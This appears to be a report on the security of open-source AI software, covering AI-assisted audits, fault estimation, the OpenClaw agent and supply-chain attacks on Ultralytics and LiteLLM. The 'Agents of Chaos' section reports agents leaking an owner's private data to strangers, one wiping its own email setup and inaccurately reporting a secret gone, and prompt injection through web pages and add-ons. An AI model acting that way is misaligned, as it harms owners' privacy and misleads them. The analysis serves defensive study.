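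They also went beyond the list by adding fuzz tests and a new layer of code that checks a PTE file as it loads. The fix review covered only the repairs. The final report still advises developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the checks have improved significantly. OSTIF's announcement tells users to install the latest release but does not repeat that warning.

ExecuTorch had faults like these before. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-336* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one with an identifier from 2025 that could crash the program and might let an attacker run code.

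### Patch the Planet

Cygan and colleagues had a language model write the list of keywords that guided their fuzzer. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced in June 2026, engineers use AI models for most stages of an audit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the process:

1. Engineers ask the project's maintainers where help would be most useful.
2. They direct OpenAI's models to search the code, build fuzz tests and compare programs that should behave alike.
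3. They reproduce each suspected fault, remove duplicates and correct the severity.
4. They report the confirmed faults privately or publicly, as the project prefers, and often write the repairs.
5. The maintainers decide which repairs to accept.

OpenAI says that an engineer reviewed every security issue before a maintainer saw it, because the models also produce many false alarms. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. A written threat model from the project helps, and security documentation greatly reduced false alarms for PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects.

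The models have made some kinds of search much faster. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a set of fuzz tests in under a day when asked to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. Another method is to search other projects for variants of an already published fault, much as the ExecuTorch auditors did with their Semgrep rules.

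The programme has also reviewed OpenClaw, the AI agent in the next section. The latest counts, from an undated tracker that Trail of Bits publishes, cover 72 codebases:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Issues reported | 2,055 |
| Issues awaiting a patch | 1,376 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches merged into the projects | 472 |
| Patches still open | 207 |

An earlier version of the tracker, Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, calls the reports "potential bugs" and says the total includes some closed during triage, the first sorting of reports. The number of real faults may therefore be below 2,055.

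Some maintainers say the programme found faults that earlier audits had missed. One reports that it found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had a security audit the year before and many people had since run AI tools on the code. Another says some long-lived bugs had escaped several audits and "an extensive LLM bug finding campaign".

Trail of Bits chose which statements to publish and does not name the speakers or their projects, so readers cannot check how serious the faults were or whether the earlier audits had covered the same code. OpenAI sells the models and Trail of Bits sells audits, so both have an incentive to count findings generously, whereas a client who pays for an audit usually hopes for few findings. The merged patches are therefore better evidence than the issue total, because a maintainer outside both companies accepted each of them.

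### Estimating the faults that remain

Two separate reviews of the same code allow a rough estimate of how many faults it contains. Suppose the first review finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including five of the first 20. The second review has then found a quarter of the faults the first one listed. If it also found a quarter of all the faults, the total is 60.

If two reviews find *a* and *b* faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Here, that is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The reviews found 30 different faults, so about 30 would remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

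With so few shared findings, the estimate is very uncertain. If the reviewers had found three faults in common instead of five, the estimate would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. The reviewers must also examine the same version and agree on what counts as one fault. If one counts a check missing from ten places as ten faults and the other counts it as one, the formula has no clear meaning.

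The more serious assumption is that a fault found by one review is no easier for the other to find than the rest. Suppose a program has 100 faults. Twenty are easy, and each reviewer finds an easy fault 80% of the time. The other 80 are hard, and each reviewer finds a hard one 5% of the time. On average:

- Each reviewer finds 16 easy faults and four hard ones, or 20 in all.
- They have about 13 in common, nearly all of them easy.
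- The estimate is 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31.

Together the reviewers have found 27 faults, so an estimated four or so remain, when 73 actually do. The estimate is too low because both reviewers, though they worked separately, were good at finding the same faults.

If the reviewers have chances *p* and *q* of finding a given fault, the estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by mean(*p*) × mean(*q*) / mean(*pq*). When the same faults are easy for both reviewers to find, mean(*pq*) is larger than mean(*p*) × mean(*q*), so the estimate is too low. Faults that neither reviewer could ever find do not affect the counts, so the estimate leaves them out.

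The estimate can also be too high if reviewers specialise in different faults and so have few findings in common. The ExecuTorch report links fuzzing to 23 findings and the auditors' own Semgrep rules to three others. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero. CodeQL's only finding was among the 23 from fuzzing, so that pair gives an estimate of 23, although the auditors found 42. These samples are too small to support an estimate, but they show how much it depends on which methods a tester compares.

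### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many faults AI reviewers miss in programs whose faults were known. A language model wrote short Python functions. Dong selected 110 that passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. AI reviewers then read each function without seeing the hidden tests.

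One reading by the main reviewer caught 10.7% of the faulty functions, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. If every reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each faulty function, eight would have caught about 60%. The actual figure of 30.0% suggests that some faults were much easier to find than others, as in the example with 100 faults. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

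Reviewers from three model families missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions after 20 readings in total. With six families and 40 readings, reviewers missed 32. Two reviews by different models can therefore agree closely and still miss many faults, so an estimate of the total number of faults based on their shared findings would probably be too low.

However, gaps in the specifications are another explanation for many of the misses. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57 cases the specification did not settle which answer was right, and a reviewer cannot be expected to catch a departure from an unwritten rule. No human checked these ratings, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. The functions were also short and had already passed some tests, so the percentages do not apply to security faults in a large program.

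Small changes in instructions also mattered. Adding one sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised flags on 56 faulty functions from 10 to 25. Flags on correct code also seemed to rise, though less clearly. Dong concludes that a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the model and its instructions.

Combining AI review with ordinary software worked better than either alone in a test on scientific data. Dong planted faults in 140 small tables. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92, the AI reviewer flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, so 45 were flagged by both. The two-reviewer formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is close to the true 140 partly by luck. The AI never noticed duplicated rows, and the program missed some mixed units that the AI caught. These differences raise the estimate,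 which probably offset the effect of the 28 faults that both missed.

In another test, a program traced every reported number to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records, but none of the 25 in which someone had entered the same wrong result everywhere. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result itself.

### Reducing the harm from unknown faults

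In October 2026, Anthropic tried a different approach that does not require finding each fault. *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used its models to look for code that was unnecessarily exposed to attackers. Removing or restricting access to such code makes any unknown fault in it less dangerous. The projects were widely used open-source software in general, not the 25 AI projects that Ada Logics had reviewed.

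The models examined more than five million lines and flagged 493 issues. In all 11 projects that require a login, an attacker could reach some of the code before logging in. The models also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without warning, 94 of which switched off a security control. In one case, which went unnoticed for 21 years, one setting required every client to prove its identity with a certificate, and a second, meant only to delay that check, cancelled it.

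Many of the 493 "flaws" in the headline are cases of unnecessary exposure, not faults that an attacker could exploit directly. Adding them to Patch the Planet's count, or comparing the two totals to judge which company's models are better, would mix different kinds of issues. The 493 figure, like OpenAI's figures, comes from the company whose models did the work.

### Has repair become scarcer than discovery?

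Trail of Bits argues that finding bugs is now the easy part of security work, and that the harder part is confirming them, judging their severity, writing fixes that maintainers will accept and coordinating their release. Patch the Planet's counts are consistent with this view, since two thirds of its reported issues have no patch. Between the two versions of the tracker, reported issues rose by 19 and merged patches by six, while the number of patches written stayed at 679.

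Anthropic expects the same pressure elsewhere. Its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to plan for about ten times as many findings and to sort and fix them fast enough to keep up. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a fund for open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers without enough time or staff to defend it.

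Some unpatched issues in the backlog may be false alarms or too minor to fix, so the backlog doesn't prove that repairs are always slow. Projects with enough active maintainers can keep up with reports, at least for a while. ExecuTorch's developers fully resolved 37 of 42 findings in about ten weeks. In Patch the Planet's first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight repairs within hours of receiving the reports.

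AI models can also write patches, but someone must still check that a patch removes the fault without breaking anything else. Maintainers had merged 70% of the 679 patches on the tracker. Fixes are therefore limited less by the writing of code than by the time of people who know the project well enough to approve a change.

A maintainer may have more known bugs than she can fix and still have worse ones that nobody has found. The ExecuTorch auditors expected more high-severity faults, and Dong's reviewers missed many faults even after repeated readings.

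Repair becomes urgent when several people can find the same fault. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Calif, a security firm in the programme, found one critical flaw with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, separately discovered and reported both vulnerabilities. If two teams of defenders can find the same faults, attackers with similar tools may find them too, so it is not safe to assume that a fault will stay unknown during the months it waits for a patch.

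### How long does a result hold?

The ExecuTorch audit covered one version of the code from January. The repairs and the new validation layer have since changed the code, and developers have other reasons to keep changing it. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be too expensive, so anyone who relies on the audit has to decide which results still apply.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when a project may reuse the result of an earlier check. Suppose a company tested whether its model makes more errors for some groups of people than for others, and wants to use that result for a new release. The signed record of the test is valid only if it meets all six conditions:

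1. Someone authorised to certify this test signed the record.
2. The rules for the test have not changed. They include the list of files it depends on, how long the result lasts and who may sign it.
3. The intended use and setting are the same.
4. Every file on the list has the same digest as before. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The model passed the test.

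Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a program that checks these conditions before a release and tried nine ways to get past it, such as altering a failed result or using a record from another setting. The program blocked eight, while a simpler version that mainly checked signatures blocked three. The attempt that got past both changed a file that affected the test but was missing from the test's list of dependencies. Every fingerprint on the list still matched, so the record looked valid.

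To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers replayed the history of 714 public data pipelines, which prepare data, train models and evaluate them in stages. All used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a stage only when something on its list of dependencies changes. For each of 38,083 commits, or saved changes to a project, they compared DVC's decision with the code and settings that each stage appeared to use.

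| What triggers a rerun | Stage runs avoided | Commits that reused an outdated stage |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed dependency | 83.4% | 3.3% |
| The same, or a change to code the stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, or a change to the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| A change to a listed dependency; everything reruns after a change to an unlisted file | 45.3% | 0.4% |

The last column counts only changes to code and settings. Including changes to the environment, such as a new version of an outside package, raises the share under DVC's rule from 3.3% to 13.2%.

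The 3.3% is an average over very different projects. Only 31% of the pipelines reused any outdated results. Outdated results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9% of reused results, compared with 2.0% in data preparation. The higher rate in evaluation is a concern because people use evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

An outdated result can still be correct, for example if a developer changed only a log message. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes were likely to affect the output. This suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was probably wrong. The researchers also tried to rerun 40 cases, but only three produced usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of those. Most of the pipelines were little-known projects, so the rate at companies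 may differ.

One case comes from the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the script that measures how evenly the model values different homes. The line was supposed to raise values below 1 to 1, but it had been lowering values above 1 to 1. The script was not on the stage's list of dependencies, so DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction. The replay found that DVC would have reused outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and in none of the 141 commits afterwards.

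Rerunning a random sample of reused stages helps less than completing the dependency lists. If a project reruns a share *ρ* of its reused results, a missing dependency that matters in *n* releases goes undetected with probability (1 − *ρ*)ⁿ. When *ρ* is 10%, this probability is still 35% after ten releases. In the replay, rerunning 10% and adding each missing dependency when it was found cut the outdated commits by at most 22%, while listing all imported code from the start cut them by 87%.

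A human audit is harder to reuse than an automated test. Its conclusions may depend on almost any file in the project, so under the fourth condition the ExecuTorch audit expired with the next change to the code it covered. The developers can still run the auditors' fuzz test and Semgrep rules on every new version to renew the evidence about the types of fault these detect, but they cannot automatically renew the judgements the auditors made by reading the code.

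An audit can also become outdated even if the code doesn't change. Suppose a team searched a library in 2023 and found nothing serious. If a model can now do weeks of a specialist's fuzzing in a day, attackers can search the same files far more thoroughly than that team did. The fifth condition accounts for this by setting a maximum age for audits, but Mukhopadhyay and Nalla leave the limit to each project's policy. When search tools improve quickly, a previously reasonable limit may become too long.

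## OpenClaw: public reports, internal checks and an outside audit

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, files, a browser and the command line, and it often holds passwords or access keys for the user's accounts. By default, a timer prompts it every 30 minutes to work through a list of standing tasks, so it can act without a new request.

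Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes its adoption since then as rapid. By mid-February 2026 it had 200,000 stars on GitHub, more than Ada Logics had counted for any of the 25 popular AI projects it looked at. OpenClaw is one of the hardest tests so far of the old argument for open source that faults in public code come to light because many people read it.

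### Many users, few readers

Millions of people were running OpenClaw in February, but very few had audited its code, according to Fort in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it has a reason to say this. But its system became the largest single source of reports by finding only 15 vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks, which suggests that few others were looking.

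Another security firm, DepthFirst, had just found a serious fault. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an attack that needed only a visit to a malicious web page:

1. The page extracted the user's token, a secret that gives access to OpenClaw.
2. With the token, the page connected to the copy of OpenClaw on the user's computer.
3. It switched off the safety controls and ran whatever commands the attacker wanted.

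Users who had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own computer were vulnerable too, because their browser made the connection. OpenClaw released a fix on 29 January, before DepthFirst published the fault. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that researchers soon found the fix incomplete and that the next version closed the remaining gap.

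### 1,309 reports in 16 weeks

In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger counts the security advisories the project received on GitHub from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The second row below follows from his figures by subtraction.

| Severity marked on the report | Received | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 0 |
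| Anything else | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 28 |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 28 |

The project published almost five advisories a day, so public scrutiny found many faults. But it received almost 12 reports a day, and someone had to read them all to find the valid ones. If each report took an hour, reading them would take 33 working weeks, enough to occupy two people full-time throughout the period. They would spend 57% of that time on reports they then rejected. Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs. Steinberger writes that the old routine of stopping everything to reproduce, patch and disclose each fault was bearable five times a year but not fifteen times a day.

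Reports marked "critical" were less likely to be valid. The project published 13% of them, compared with 43% of the others. Steinberger blames incentives, since a published vulnerability in a famous project helps a researcher's career. The real difference may be smaller, because if maintainers lowered the severity of some valid reports before publishing them, those reports would no longer count among the 109 marked critical.

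The 535 published advisories vary a lot in importance. Of those summarized on GitLab, one concerns a fault in a script that only OpenClaw's developers run, and another concerns a fault in a procedure open only to administrators. Both faults are much less dangerous to users than the web page attack DepthFirst reported.

Steinberger also says that incoming reports have dropped significantly, and he credits the project's security work. That is plausible, but reports would also drop if researchers moved on to newer projects or learned which reports OpenClaw rejects. It would be better evidence if equally skilled people found fewer faults than before in the same amount of search time.

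Even 1,309 reports can't show that any component is free of faults. OpenClaw lets its owner list the people who may give it sensitive orders. According to an advisory on NixOS, the program also accepted the ID of a WhatsApp group in place of an approved person's, so someone with less access could give those orders. The fault appeared in a March version, while many reports were still coming in, and lasted until version 2026.6.6.

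### What counts as a fault

OpenClaw's maintainers use a written threat model to sort the reports. It assumes that each gateway, the program that links the model to its tools and message channels, serves one trusted person or a group whose members trust one another. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) warns that the software does not protect hostile users who share an agent from each other. People who don't trust each other should run separate gateways with separate passwords and keys.

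The threat model leads to verdicts like these:

| What an attacker does | A fault in OpenClaw? |
|---|---|
| Gives sensitive orders through the ID of a WhatsApp group | Yes: the owner never gave him that permission |
| Reads a file outside the sandbox, the closed area in which commands can run | Yes: the sandbox exists to prevent this |
| Reads the owner's files through an agent that the owner shared with him | No: people who share an agent share its access |
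| Reads the owner's files through a plugin that the owner installed | No: plugins have the same trust as OpenClaw itself |
| Plants false information in the agent's memory files, having gained the ability to edit them | No: anyone who can edit these files already counts as trusted |

A threat model of this kind is useful because it turns "OpenClaw is safe" into a claim that someone could disprove: people the owner has not given access to cannot use the agent's permissions. The maintainers also don't have to argue about every report from scratch.

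But it also affects the share of invalid reports. A report can be invalid because the attack doesn't work, or because it works and the project considers the result normal. Steinberger's examples of bad reports are all of the second kind. They include accurate complaints that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code and that someone who already has the token can do damage. He doesn't say how many of the 746 rejected reports described attacks that work, and outsiders can't count them because rejected advisories normally stay private.

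Users can therefore suffer serious harm even when OpenClaw has no fault as its maintainers define one. In January, the security firm Koi Security found that attackers had uploaded professional-looking "skills", or add-ons, to OpenClaw's official marketplace. According to SecurityWeek, the skills came with instructions to install a helper program, which then stole data, including the keys to OpenClaw. The theft could have happened even if all of OpenClaw's own code worked as intended.

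Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a web page causes the model to send a file to a stranger. If the owner had allowed the agent to read web pages and send files, the agent stayed within its permissions, and a maintainer could reasonably close the report. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw from the attacker's perspective and lists instructions hidden in search results, messages and add-ons as a way to get in. Both approaches make sense for their purpose. Maintainers need to know what to repair, while users need to know what can go wrong, much of which is missing from the list of published faults.

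### Checks before release

Steinberger's post also describes how the project checks new code before users get it. Two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, examine proposed changes, along with OpenAI's Codex Security and checks the maintainers wrote. End-to-end tests, which run the agent through whole tasks, now run automatically on every change, where previously someone had to run them on a laptop. Steinberger used to make releases alone, but now he and an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation, the body being set up to run the project, follow a script with fixed checks and sign off on each one.

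These practices go well beyond those of most projects in the Ada Logics audit, only one of which ran security static analysis on every change. But Steinberger doesn't say how many faults the tools catch or miss. Knowing which tools he uses is little help in judging this, since CodeQL and Semgrep's ready-made rules together produced one finding in ExecuTorch, where auditors found 42 faults. He also doesn't say whether the end-to-end tests include hostile web pages or messages. Tests that only check whether the agent can finish its tasks would still pass if it also followed instructions from strangers.

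The developers have also moved functions out of the core program and into plugins. This gives attackers less code to target and makes users who install few plugins safer. For users who install many, much of the risk has moved to plugin code, which the threat model treats as trusted.

The add-on marketplace has its own scanner, which raises many false alarms. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose add-ons the scanner had wrongly flagged. The post doesn't include a count of harmful add-ons that the scanner missed.

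### The dispute over "Agents of Chaos"

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports at least ten significant security breaches. Four of the agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own virtual machine, and chatted with its owner and other people on Discord, a messaging service.

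In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it repeatedly and twice approved a drastic solution, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

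Another agent refused to give a researcher the social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. The agent that wiped its email setup also gave information to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry. It sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine.

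The agents resisted some attacks. One declined to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or a picture to other agents, and it rejected more than 14 variations of a fake administrator command. Someone posing as the owner of two agents told them that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the message, but they checked the story by asking that same account, where the impostor would have answered if the story had been true.

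Shapira and colleagues showed that an agent set up this way can leak its owner's email, which disproves any claim that it never does. They did not try to measure how often agents fail, so the study doesn't show whether a leak happens once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

Steinberger objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw with administrator rights, "disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing", and presented the results as what users get by default. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and in his view, if strangers can talk to an agent and use its tools, the design is working as intended. He adds that the paper has since acknowledged the disabled guardrails, but the headlines still don't mention them. The headline of Tangermann's article, *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, doesn't mention any special setup.

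He is right about much of this. The February version disclosed that the agents had unrestricted access to the command line and, in some cases, administrator rights. It did not say that this differed from the default, or that OpenClaw advises against letting untrusted people talk to an agent. Shapira and colleagues added both points in a revised version, where they call their setup "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

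His complaint about sandboxing is weaker. OpenClaw's documentation from that month lists the sandbox as "off" by default, so a new user would not have had one either. The researchers' virtual machines also gave some protection that a normal installation lacks, because on a personal computer OpenClaw could by default reach all the local files, passwords and services.

Some of the failures also don't depend on the unusual permissions. An agent can leak an email if it can read its owner's mail and reply to someone else. Following the advice to keep strangers off Discord would have prevented the leaks in the study, but an assistant that answers its owner's email has to read strangers' messages even if only one person uses it. The researchers could settle much of the dispute by repeating the attacks with both the default and the recommended settings.

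### Default, common or recommended settings?

Steinberger defends OpenClaw when it is used the way he recommends, while Shapira and colleagues tested a setup that some people might build. A new installation differs from both.

A claim that covers only recommended settings is the easiest for a project to defend, because each added recommendation excludes some failures from the claim. With enough recommendations, the claim would apply only to a setup that nobody uses. A claim about default settings covers everyone who keeps them, and these users are the least likely to have read the security advice.

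A claim about common settings would be most informative about actual harm, but making one requires knowing how people use the software. The evidence on this is patchy for OpenClaw. SecurityWeek reports that the internet scanning company Censys found 21,639 copies exposed to the public internet on 31 January. OpenClaw's threat model excludes such exposure, so its maintainers could reject a report about any of these copies if the reported problem depended on it.

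A small group with risky settings can account for most of the harm. Suppose an agent loses data in one task in 10,000 with the recommended settings and one in 100 with risky ones. If a tenth of users choose the risky settings and everyone gives the agent equally many tasks, the average rate is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

That is about one task in 900, or 11 times the rate the project could truthfully advertise for its recommended setup. About 92% of the losses would come from the 10% of users with risky settings.

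A project chooses its default settings but can't take responsibility for every change users make, so its main safety claim should cover the defaults. It should make separate claims for the recommended settings and for any common setup known to be riskier. If the defaults are too dangerous to make a claim about, the project has a reason to change them.

OpenClaw changed some of its defaults in version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that setup now stops before it installs a copy that people could reach over a network without logging in. This deals with one of the most dangerous common mistakes without requiring users to read anything.

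Other defaults still differ from the recommendations. Version 2.0 has a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off, although Steinberger, in his reply to "Agents of Chaos", tells groups and companies to turn sandboxing on. Version 2.0 also stores passwords and keys unencrypted. Both details about version 2.0 come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

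The new version also lets several people work with one agent in shared sessions. Owners or administrators decide whether each person can only read, can suggest changes, or can take part directly. Pogorelec reports that the developers say these controls are not a security boundary. This is consistent with the threat model as long as everyone in the session trusts one another. But easier sharing will probably make shared agents more common, including among people who have never considered what a colleague could do with the agent's access.

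### Twenty-four more faults

In September 2026, OpenClaw published a recap of an audit that Trail of Bits carried out as part of the Patch the Planet programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's Codex to help search the code and had its specialists review what Codex found. Because the figures come from a language model's summary of the audited project's own account, they are weaker evidence than figures from an auditor's own report.

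According to the summary, the same few mistakes kept recurring. The examples here are made up, apart from the one for the third mistake.

- **Permissions got lost between steps.** A user who may only read files asks the agent for a summary. The agent starts a second process to help, and that process does not inherit the restriction, so it can also change files.
- **One thing had several names.** The owner blocks an account under one name, but the program also knows it by another and lets it in.
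- **The program checked one thing and used another.** GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes an earlier fault of this type, which OpenClaw fixed in the spring. The program first checked that a file was inside the sandbox and then opened it in a separate step. An attacker who changed what the path pointed to between the two steps could read any file.
- **Long tasks kept old permissions.** The owner withdraws someone's access at noon, but a task that this person started at eleven carries on with it.

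The third mistake is the most telling because OpenClaw had published and fixed one instance of it months earlier, yet others remained. A general remedy would be to make every part of the program open files through one function that checks and reads in a single step. A static analysis rule could then enforce the use of that function.

All four are mistakes in ordinary code for granting permissions, and a programmer can fix them. Most of the problems in "Agents of Chaos" are different, because the agent had permission to send an email and the model misjudged whether it should. An audit could find and remove every permission bug and still leave these errors of judgment in place.

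The audit confirmed 24 faults in OpenClaw, none of them critical. Whether that shows the program had become much safer since the spring depends on how hard the auditors looked. ClawBeat calls the audit comprehensive but doesn't report how much time the auditors spent or which components they covered. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives the programme's standard offer as one engineer for one week. Twenty-four faults would be a lot for one engineer to find in a week, given that hundreds of people had been searching the program for months, but the number would be more reassuring if a large team had spent the summer on it.

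According to the summary, OpenClaw repaired "all actionable issues". It released the repairs in version 2026.8.1, also known as 2.0, and in a long-term support version. Some of the 24 issues may remain if they were not considered actionable. Users of older versions have the faults until they update, and many were slow to update after the January fixes.

### OpenAI's part in the audit

Trail of Bits is a separate company from OpenClaw, and its specialists had found uncomfortable faults in earlier work for paying clients. But OpenAI's ties to the project complicate the audit's independence. OpenAI has employed Steinberger since February, and he runs its Claw Labs team. It gives OpenClaw financial and technical support, computing for its models and the Codex Security tool. It also runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, and OpenAI's models did part of the searching.

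OpenAI sells the models, so it benefits if they find many faults, and it also benefits if OpenClaw looks safe. An audit that reports many faults, none of them critical and all the actionable ones fixed, serves both interests. A well-run audit of an improving project could easily end the same way, so this outcome isn't evidence that anyone softened the findings. But readers can't rule that out from the outcome alone.

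It is also unclear who chose the scope. One maintainer of an unnamed project praised the programme's opening conversation about where to look, because it let the team point out code that earlier reviews had neglected. A team could also use that conversation to steer auditors away from an awkward area, and readers could tell which had happened only if the scope were published.

The audit adds outside expertise to OpenClaw's own checks, but it falls short of an independent external audit, which requires an auditor with no stake in the result. Trail of Bits has a continuing partnership with a company that has such a stake. Vulnerability reports from strangers are less affected by this problem, though many of the people who submit them want publicity or customers, and the project alone decides which reports to reject.

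Publishing the auditors' full report would help more than any assurance about motives, as it did with the Safetensors audit, whose sponsors also wanted a good result. Trail of Bits publishes reports that its clients clear for release. A full report on OpenClaw would let readers check how long the auditors worked, which parts they left out, how severe each fault was, and whether they accepted the project's threat model or tested what happens outside it.

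## Ultralytics and LiteLLM: signed releases, scanners and certificates in two attacks

Trail of Bits searched OpenClaw's source code for faults, but most users of open-source AI software install a package built from the source. An attacker who alters the package can harm them without changing any code that auditors read. Attackers did this to Ultralytics, a computer vision library, in December 2024, and to LiteLLM, a library for calling language models from many companies, in March 2026. In October 2026 an attacker targeted LiteLLM again, and this time LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious version.

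### Four checks on one release

Suppose the imaginary file agent from the first section publishes release 2.4 on PyPI. The release reaches a user in five steps:

1. A maintainer approves the last change and marks one saved state of the code as release 2.4.
2. A build server fetches that code and produces a package file. A provenance attestation records which code and which process the server used. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat this step and get an identical file.
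3. The server signs the file and uploads it to PyPI.
4. The user's installer downloads the file, computes its checksum and compares the result with a lock file, which lists the exact files the user accepted earlier. The installer could also check the signature and the attestation.
5. The user runs the program. None of the four checks examines what it does.

A checksum detects tampering only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file, so a lock file stores the checksum with the user's own project. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same checksum.

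A developer signs a file by combining it with a private key to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. Users must get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

On PyPI, attestations come with Trusted Publishing. A project's maintainers tell PyPI which automated process in which repository may upload its packages, and PyPI gives that process a short-lived credential. Without Trusted Publishing, projects upload with a token, a secret that works until someone revokes it.

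Reproducible builds take more preparation. A build that writes the current time into the package produces a different file on every run, so developers have to remove such differences before anyone can compare two builds.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file is identical to the one the user accepted earlier | The user may have accepted a malicious file |
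| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact file | A thief may have used the key, or the owner may have signed without knowing what the file contained |
| Provenance attestation | The named process built or published this file | An attacker may have tampered with the process |
| Reproducible build | Building this source again gives this file | The source may be malicious, or both builders may have used the same tampered tools |

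### Ultralytics: a true statement about a malicious file

The first malicious version of Ultralytics appeared on PyPI on 4 December 2024. It downloaded a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer (Schneier, *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*). The attacker had got into the project's build process through a previously reported weakness.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used attestations to establish that the first malicious packages had come through the project's usual automatic process. The attacker had therefore not simply uploaded them with a stolen token, and the malicious code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build. Investigators later traced it to the build cache, a store of files that the process reuses to save time.

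The attestations on these packages were valid. They correctly recorded that a particular process in the Ultralytics repository had published the files, but they did not cover what the files would do on a user's computer.

According to Socket, a security firm, an engineer at Trail of Bits cited the valid attestations to rebut a claim that PyPI itself was at fault. Trail of Bits had helped build the attestation system and so had a reason to defend it. The attestations cleared PyPI, but they also proved that malware can have a valid attestation.

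Removing a malicious package does not fix the process that produced it. According to the times in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version was available for more than 12 hours. The same compromised process released a second one three and a half hours after the first was removed.

On 7 December the attacker published two more versions, this time using an old upload token that the project had never revoked. PyPI suggests the token may have been left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing. These versions had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. An installer that kept a record of how earlier releases were published to PyPI could have rejected them. PyPI described such tools as a future development, so in 2024 the missing attestations mainly helped investigators afterwards.

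### LiteLLM in March: the scanner was the way in

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically before a release. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy and used it to reach projects that depended on it. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*, report that LiteLLM's release process automatically installed the newest Trivy without pinning its version or verifying its checksum.

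The tampered Trivy scanner exposed LiteLLM's upload token, which the attackers used on 24 March to publish two malicious versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms this route, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also attributes the attack to Trivy. The malware collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it.

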